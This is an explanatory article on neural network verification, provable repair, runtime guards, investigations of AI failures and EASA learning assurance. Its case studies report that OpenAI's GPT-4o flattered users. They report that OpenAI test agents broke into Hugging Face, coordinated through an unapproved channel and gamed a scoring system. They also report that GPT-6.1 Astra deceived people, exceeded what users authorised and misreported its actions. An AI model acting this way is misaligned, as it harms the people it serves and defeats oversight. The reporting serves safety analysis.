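A repaired network can pass three million tests and still fail on another input. A mathematical proof can rule out such failures, at least for inputs that an engineer can describe. In neural network verification, the engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition. A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates with whole ranges of numbers instead of running the network on one input at a time. It either produces a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition), or runs out of time without an answer.

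### A proof for two neurons

Take a network with one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU, a function that many networks apply to their sums, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose y must never exceed 1.2.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network step by step. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output also lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so they never reach 1 together.

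A better method splits the range at x = 0.5, where the first neuron switches on, and keeps the formulas:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron gives 0, so y = 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, both neurons are on, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which rises from 0.5 to 1.

The true range of y is therefore 0.5 to 1, and the requirement holds for every x. Splitting without keeping the formulas would not have proved this, because interval arithmetic on the second half still gives an upper bound of 1.5 for y.

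### Why the work can explode

The verifier had to split on only one neuron, because 1 − x is never negative in this region. A neuron is undecided if some inputs in the region switch it on and others leave it off. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. Ten undecided neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

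This result describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Settling whether one neuron is on or off can settle many others, because some combinations never occur. When Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, they often found that considering the on and off cases separately for about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest.

The test case was a set of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

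One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a set limit when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 of the networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

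The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It keeps a linear formula as an upper and a lower limit for each neuron, splits cases only where those limits are too loose, and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how uneven the reach of verification is:

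| Network's task | Weights | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 100% |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixel values change slightly | 100% |
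| Labelling small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 88.5% |
| Labelling small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 80.0% |
| Labelling small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 61.5% |

The largest network did better than the small transformers, so size alone does not decide the outcome. Transformers also use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the last three benchmarks leave out problems that a simple method could already prove. Even VGG-16 has fewer weights than Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small language model whose loops GPT-6 Astra stopped.

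A network that is easy to verify may also be less accurate. Kaulen's benchmark uses networks trained to be provable. One of them labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and for 66.0% of the photographs α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

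Verifiers themselves contain bugs. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most problems with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers and settled 3,108 problems, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

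Most of these tools also analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the processor that runs it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof checkers already do for ordinary software. Until then, a claimed proof about a network deserves somewhat less trust than the proofs of seL4.

When engineers cannot obtain an absolute proof, or a known counterexample rules one out, they can seek a weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property when inputs follow a stated distribution. The method covers whole regions of inputs, unlike a statistical test, but the result depends on whether real encounters follow that distribution.

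### Turning a repair into a linear program

A counterexample tells engineers that a network needs repair, and the same geometry can help them find one. Suppose the two-neuron network must now keep y at or below 0.8. It breaks this rule at both ends of the range, where y is 1. To repair the output layer, an engineer gives each neuron an output weight:

y = a × ReLU(2x − 1) + b × ReLU(1 − x).

In the original network, a and b are both 1. On each half of the range, y is a straight line, and a straight line stays at or below 0.8 if both of its ends do. Three points therefore cover all the infinitely many values of x:

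- At x = 0, b ≤ 0.8.
- At x = 0.5, 0.5b ≤ 0.8.
- At x = 1, a ≤ 0.8.

The smallest total change that satisfies all three limits lowers both weights to 0.8. Finding it is a linear program, and existing solvers can solve such problems with many thousands of unknowns. A solver can also prove that no repair exists. For example, if y also had to stay at or above 0.5, the midpoint would require b to be at least 1, which contradicts the first limit. The engineer would then have to change a different layer.

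Earlier layers are harder because changing a weight inside a ReLU has two effects. Raising the 2 to 4 in ReLU(2x − 1) makes the line steeper and moves the point where the neuron switches on from x = 0.5 to x = 0.25. The output no longer changes in proportion to the weight, so a linear program cannot describe the relationship between them.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) solves this by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second uses that pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy. The switching points therefore stay where they were, and the output changes linearly with the weights of any one layer in the second copy.

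For a finite list of inputs, the method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that corrects them all, or proves that no change to that layer of the second copy can do so. It can also correct every point in a region, but only if the network's functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. The solver needs the corners of every piece, and the number of pieces grows so fast with the number of dimensions that Sotoudeh and Thakur worked only with lines and flat, two-dimensional slices.

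Neither guarantee covers anything else. Keeping the change small usually limits the damage, as a test on SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network, illustrates. The original network correctly labelled 18.6% of 752 difficult photographs. With the best choice of layer, the repair took under nine minutes and the network then labelled all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs also got them all right, but it took more than an hour and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13.4 points.

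Later methods relax some of these limits. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that guarantees a repair for whole regions without a second copy, so the result is still an ordinary network. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes a method that repairs regions with up to 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit. Nawas, Tao and Thakur extend provable repair to transformers in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, but guarantee the repair only for the listed images. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses a solver to find the smallest change to a network's last layer that provably removes unfair treatment in a set of cases.

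### Repairing a collision-avoidance network

One of the ten ACAS Xu properties says that if the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample after about 11 hours of computing. This confirmed a fault that had also shown up in simulations, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network.

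Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the same network, which has 13,350 weights. The property covers a five-dimensional region, too many dimensions for their method, so they chose ten flat slices that contained violations. A linear program also cannot express "either of two answers", so at each point they required whichever of the two the original network had scored better. The solver proved that only the last layer could be repaired in this way. They then tested points outside the ten slices and compared the result with fine-tuning:

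| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other violations corrected, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |
| Correct answers broken, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The proof shows that the fix passes the first check on the ten slices, since no violation remains at any of their infinitely many points. Fine-tuning failed that check, increasing the number of sampled repair points the network got wrong from 3 to 181. On the second check, provable repair corrected 95% of the related failures, which is good but leaves 290 violations of a safety rule.

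The third check relies only on a sample. If the 5,466 points were independent, finding no regressions would put the regression rate below about 0.055%, but points taken from a few slices resemble one another, so the true rate could be higher. To replace this estimate with a proof, engineers would have to run a verifier on the repaired network for every property that the old one satisfied, which is now quick for ACAS Xu.

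A more ambitious approach searches for a repair that keeps all those properties from the start. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places this problem in a complexity class that is probably much harder than that of ordinary verification. A verifier searches for unknown inputs to multiply by known weights, while a repair tool searches for unknown weights, which multiply one another from layer to layer. Changing only one layer avoids multiplying unknown weights together but misses repairs that require changes to several layers.

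Correct advice at each moment also does not guarantee a safe flight, because an aircraft moves between one piece of advice and the next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair tool that calculates every state the vehicle could reach over many steps. If some of these states are unsafe, the tool goes back through the earlier steps until it finds one where a different action would have avoided the danger, and changes the controller there.

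These controllers divide all possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each, so a patch can change the action in chosen cells and provably leave every other cell's action alone. This is an unusually strong guarantee about behavior outside the repair. The tool made unsafe controllers provably safe in three simulated tasks, including one in which a car keeps its distance from the car ahead. However, few networks have this structure, and the proof of safety relies on equations that describe how the vehicle moves.

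### Writing down "pedestrian"

All these methods need a specification that a computer can check. Distance is one of the inputs to ACAS Xu, so an engineer can write "if the distance is above this number, the score must be below that one". A camera network receives only pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian.

The usual substitute is robustness. The engineer takes one correctly labelled picture and uses a verifier to try to prove that the label survives any small change to the pixels. This property is useful, but it covers only the pictures closest to that one, so it does not show that the network will recognise a different pedestrian, or the same one a step further to the left. One of the competition's benchmarks covers real camera movement, but only by about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Even robustness can fail. For three networks that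 read traffic signs, the verifiers found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties and proved none.

Another approach makes the picture depend on something measurable. One benchmark joins two networks. The first generates a road scene from a car's distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The engineer can then state the requirement as a limit on the difference between the given and estimated distances. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 such problems. But a proof covers only scenes that the first network can generate, so it does not cover fog if that network never generates a car in fog.

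Researchers have also looked for concepts inside the network. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that derives rules from the activity of neurons. Some of these rules involve features that people recognise, which could link a network to its high-level requirements. However, such a rule connects one part of the network to another, so it can hold even when the network fails to detect a pedestrian. For example, if the neurons that respond to pedestrians stay inactive when someone walks past in a bulky costume, the car may keep driving without breaking the rule.

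These substitutes are useful, but none of them specifies what counts as a pedestrian. Even numerical specifications can be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. A repair tool given that property would have changed acceptable behaviour in 35 networks.

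### Guarding a network that nobody can prove

If engineers can't prove anything useful about a network, they can leave it unchanged and prove that a small program, called a runtime guard, is correct. The guard checks each action the network outputs before the machine carries it out. If the action could lead to danger, the guard switches control to a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify like ordinary software.

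Suppose a network drives a car and the fallback is to brake hard. The car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and can accelerate at up to 2. The guard checks ten times a second. Before letting the network act for another tenth of a second, it assumes the worst, which is full acceleration. The car would cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and it would then need

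20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 metres

to stop. The guard therefore lets the network continue only if the road is clear for at least 42.8 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the guard needs a reading of 43.8.

The proof works one step at a time. If the car now has room to stop, then either the network's next action leaves it with room to stop, or the guard rejects that action and the car brakes while it still has room. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does, and the proof is the same length for a network of any size.

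A guard has to recognise states from which no action is safe long before the accident. At 20 metres per second, a guard that blocked only actions leading to a crash in the next tenth of a second would step in about two metres before the obstacle, too late to brake. Kresse and colleagues make the same point about repairs that consider only the next step.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road the car might brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which doubles the stopping distance, and the guard would intervene too late. The limit on horizontal velocity in Ariane 4's software was a similar assumption, which held until conditions changed. The fallback must also lead to a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a manoeuvre it can safely continue.

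Above all, the guard must be able to measure everything its rule mentions. This one needs the car's speed and the distance to whatever lies ahead, which radar can measure without recognising any object. If the guard got the distance from the same camera network that drives the car, it would also miss any person the network overlooked. Because the guard cannot tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, it has to brake for both. Making it ignore bags would require a second recognition network, which would bring back the specification problem.

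The recycling plant's 30-gram limit can serve as a guard in the same way if heavier objects go to a bin for people to sort instead of to the crusher. An engineer could prove that the software always follows this rule, and if the scale is accurate, the 45-gram battery with the torn sleeve will never reach the crusher. But the proof covers only weight, because that is all the scale measures. A lithium button cell weighs about 3 grams, and if the network labels it a can, the guard will let it through.

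## What have investigations of real failures established?

Most networks in everyday use have no specification precise enough to prove that they meet it, so when one fails, its developer has to work from logs, tests and training records. Six cases between 2018 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what failed, how far back investigators traced the cause, what the developer changed, and what evidence showed that the change worked. The companies involved wrote several of these accounts themselves. If an account mentions no experiment, someone may still have run one without publishing it.

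### A chatbot that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained what it thought had happened.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of them and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably favoured agreement. In an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal,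 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several tests did not detect the problem. The new model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so if users rated flattering answers more highly, the trial would favour flattery too.

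OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. Under NASA's traceability rule, this would have counted as an unverified requirement. Ordinary record-keeping could have revealed the missing test, even if nobody understood how the network worked.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user ratings were good.

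Going back to the old version was a sensible way to stop the harm. It also gives good evidence that something in the update caused the failure, but it doesn't show which part, because it removed every change at once. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, and its account describes no such experiment. The suspected reward is therefore a plausible cause that nobody has publicly tested by itself.

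### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI traced a much odder failure further. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

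The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that it was concentrated in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions asking for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without it:

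(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The instructions could explain some of this, but the increase from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect the training. With help from its coding agent Codex, the team compared answers the model had produced during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

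This still did not explain why the model mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen Nerdy. The team tracked how often it did so during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that a habit learned under one set of instructions had spread to others. It also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Models can write such examples, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can end up in the training data for the next. The same habit included mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

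OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the team found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

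This is a detailed and convincing trace. Each finding narrowed the search, and the comparison of answers to the same tasks is much stronger evidence than a general rise in mentions of goblins would have been. But the answers that mentioned goblins may have differed from the others in more than that one word. Using the reward system to score the same answer twice, once with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word, would have tested whether the word itself affected the score.

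The results so far also do not show whether the repair worked. Retiring Nerdy removed a set of instructions that triggered the habit, and the Codex instruction is a patch. A goblin count for a model trained without the reward and the creature words would test the suspected root cause, but OpenAI's April account does not give one. A programmer who finds a faulty line can rebuild the program within minutes, but OpenAI already had the next model in development with the same fault.

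### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

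The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour. At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly four times its stopping distance when braking at 7 metres per second squared. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

The records explain part of this. According to the NTSB statement that Rappler quotes, the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. *Blind Spot* adds that the software reset its tracking each time it reclassified the object, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake hard or steer away. Uber's developers had disabled those emergency responses because they were known to behave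 erratically. The car slowed only gradually and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that sets in when a machine does most of the driving, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It listed the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's limited oversight of testing as further factors.

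The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the classification error. The NTSB treated such errors as expected in a system still under development, so it asked whether Uber had planned for them. This approach works well for finding organisational causes, which NASA's rules would also count as the root causes, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the software did not settle on the label "pedestrian".

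Before the crash, Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Afterward, it made them available while its own software was driving, which the NTSB considered an improvement because they could act as a backup. Uber also changed the software. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the agency the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

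If that is right, the new software passes when the original failure is rerun. But the claim came from the company and concerns a single crash. It does not show how the software would handle other people crossing in the dark, or whether it would now brake for things that aren't there. The restored Volvo systems deserve more weight because they could help even if Uber's software misjudged someone again.

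### Waymo's school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo traced this to a particular version of its software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

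Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The fourth rule at the recycling plant failed similarly, when a change to another rule sent it objects it had never had to handle.

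Waymo's engineers found this cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They changed the software so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of its way. Between 5 and 17 November they installed the new version on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The recall followed in December and required no further work on the cars. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

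The diagnosis identifies precisely which parts interacted, and the timing supports it. The recall report does not explain why the new predictions were wrong, or whether they came from a retrained network. It mentions a successful validation but does not describe the tests. The new version also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a sharp drop in incidents would not show which change had worked.

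Violations continued after the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cases may have happened before every car had the new software, but the December one happened after. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents by late January, and that the district said they had continued after the recall.

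One of these later incidents had an at least partly different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a message asking a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

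Correcting the faulty predictions would not have prevented this, because a person gave the car permission. The November repair may have removed the fault that Waymo traced but left another that could cause the same failure and put children getting on the bus in the same danger.

Federal investigators have not settled the matter. NHTSA opened its first evaluation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the causes, the failure mechanism and an explanation of the software's decisions in each incident. That evaluation is now closed. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).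 The NTSB, which is investigating separately, had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March 2026.

NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden, that Waymo reports no citations since March, and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

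Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the failure continued but is little evidence of whether the repair helped. The faulty version was in wide use for about 9 weeks before the update was complete, and about 50 more weeks passed before the new query. If incidents began with that version and half of them came after the update, the weekly rate fell by about four fifths. If 85% came after it, the rate did not fall at all. A fair comparison would also allow for school holidays and the number of buses the cars met.

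### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. The company published its own investigation in August and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July.

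In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI explained that the models involved, including one it had not yet released, had reduced refusals for the evaluation, meaning they were less likely than usual to turn down requests involving hacking. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company plans stronger security for its research systems, closer monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, changes to how it trains and tests models, and a faster, more centralised response to incidents.

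For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents themselves. They found that the agents had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that the agents put much of their effort into getting the test's scoring system to accept cheating. On this account, they were trying to get a good score in a way OpenAI had not intended, as in other cases of reward hacking.

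The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI's account shows what allowed the agents to do damage, and METR's shows what they were trying to achieve. Neither establishes which part of training, if any, taught the models to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

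Better isolation and monitoring are worth having whatever the answer is, for the same reason that a runtime guard is. Whether the changes to training have worked is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and later expanded its discussion of the tests that relate to the incident. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This caution is right, particularly for models that may recognise when someone is testing them.

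### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the actions a user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

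These tests found regressions before the public could encounter them, which the 2025 tests of GPT-4o had failed to do. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and in this case they did. But OpenAI did not announce what in the training had caused the deception. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company would investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research.

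Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception. A good result there would be a reason to release the new model, but would not by itself show that anyone had found the fault in the old one, because the two models may differ in many ways.

### How far back each explanation went

| Case | Earliest cause named | Was that cause tested alone? | Evidence that the change worked |
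|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Several changes to training, including a new reward | No, the rollback removed them all together | OpenAI restored a version that users already had |
| Goblins | A reward for a playful personality | Partly, by comparing scores for the same tasks | Fewer goblins without Nerdy, but no published result from retraining |
| Uber crash | Uber's safety culture | No | Uber's own claim about the original crash |
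| Waymo's school buses | New predictions interacting with an older feature | No, the update included other changes | Violations continued, and an inquiry is open |
| Hugging Face break-in | Test conditions and the agents' pursuit of a score | No published test | Later tests, whose limits OpenAI acknowledges |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None made public | No | None, because OpenAI withheld the model |

The goblin investigation went furthest into the training of a network, which was easier because the word "goblin" is simple to count. The team could measure the habit in millions of answers and search for rewards that favoured it. Sycophancy is harder to count because whether a sentence is flattery or fair praise depends on the conversation. OpenAI did not report using training-data attribution or examining signals inside the network in either case. Searching the data, comparing rewards and checking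 which users saw the problem were enough to find a cause worth acting on.

The driving investigations found causes in software design, remote assistance and management, which people can inspect without understanding the network's weights. This is partly because such causes matter a great deal in real systems, but it may also reflect what investigators were able to examine. If a network's mistake has no explanation that people can understand, investigators can still give a true and useful account of the other causes.

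None of the six has a published experiment that changes only the suspected root cause and shows the failure disappearing. The Ariane investigators reproduced their failure in simulation within weeks. Retraining a large model twice to study one behavior would be expensive, but Google showed with its paired training runs on shortcuts that a smaller test is possible. OpenAI could fine-tune two copies of a small model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and count how often each mentions goblins.

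## What do regulators require before approval when traceability is out of reach?

Investigators in all six of those cases worked backwards from a failure, but a regulator that approves aircraft equipment or medical devices has to decide before anything has gone wrong. For conventional aircraft software, it can ask for links from each requirement down to the code, but nobody can supply such links for a network's weights. Regulators have therefore turned to controls on data, training and testing, and to limits on where a network may operate.

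### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute for traceability "learning assurance". Its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines this as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements and work on data it was not trained on. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) says the older method falls short because the behaviour of a learned system may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

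Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing at each level. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software with neural networks, turned the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. In the first V, engineers train a network until it passes its tests on the developer's computers. In the second, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again.

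The table sets EASA's demands beside their nearest equivalents in conventional software. The match is only approximate.

| Stage | What the applicant has to show | Conventional equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the network must do, in which conditions, and what data it needs | Links from system requirements to high-level and low-level requirements |
| Data management | The origin of each dataset, the quality of its labels and every processing step | Links from low-level requirements to code |
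| Learning process management | The architecture, loss function, starting weights and other settings | Software design documents |
| Training and verification | Repeatable training, and good results on separate test data | Code reviews, and tests linked to requirements |
| Implementation | Every conversion of the network and its effect on behaviour | Links from source code to the compiled program |
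| Verification on the target hardware | Results that match the trained network's within a stated tolerance | Tests of the compiled program |
| Independent check of data and learning | Tests that cover all the approved conditions | Code coverage and the search for orphan code |

Cima and colleagues use the example of a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Its developer starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is approved to operate. These might include altitude, cloud, the height of the sun and the amount of blur from vibration. EASA wants the developer to trace each of these conditions to the conditions in which the whole aircraft system will operate. Ordinary traceability still works at this level, although *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA offers little guidance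 on how to do it.

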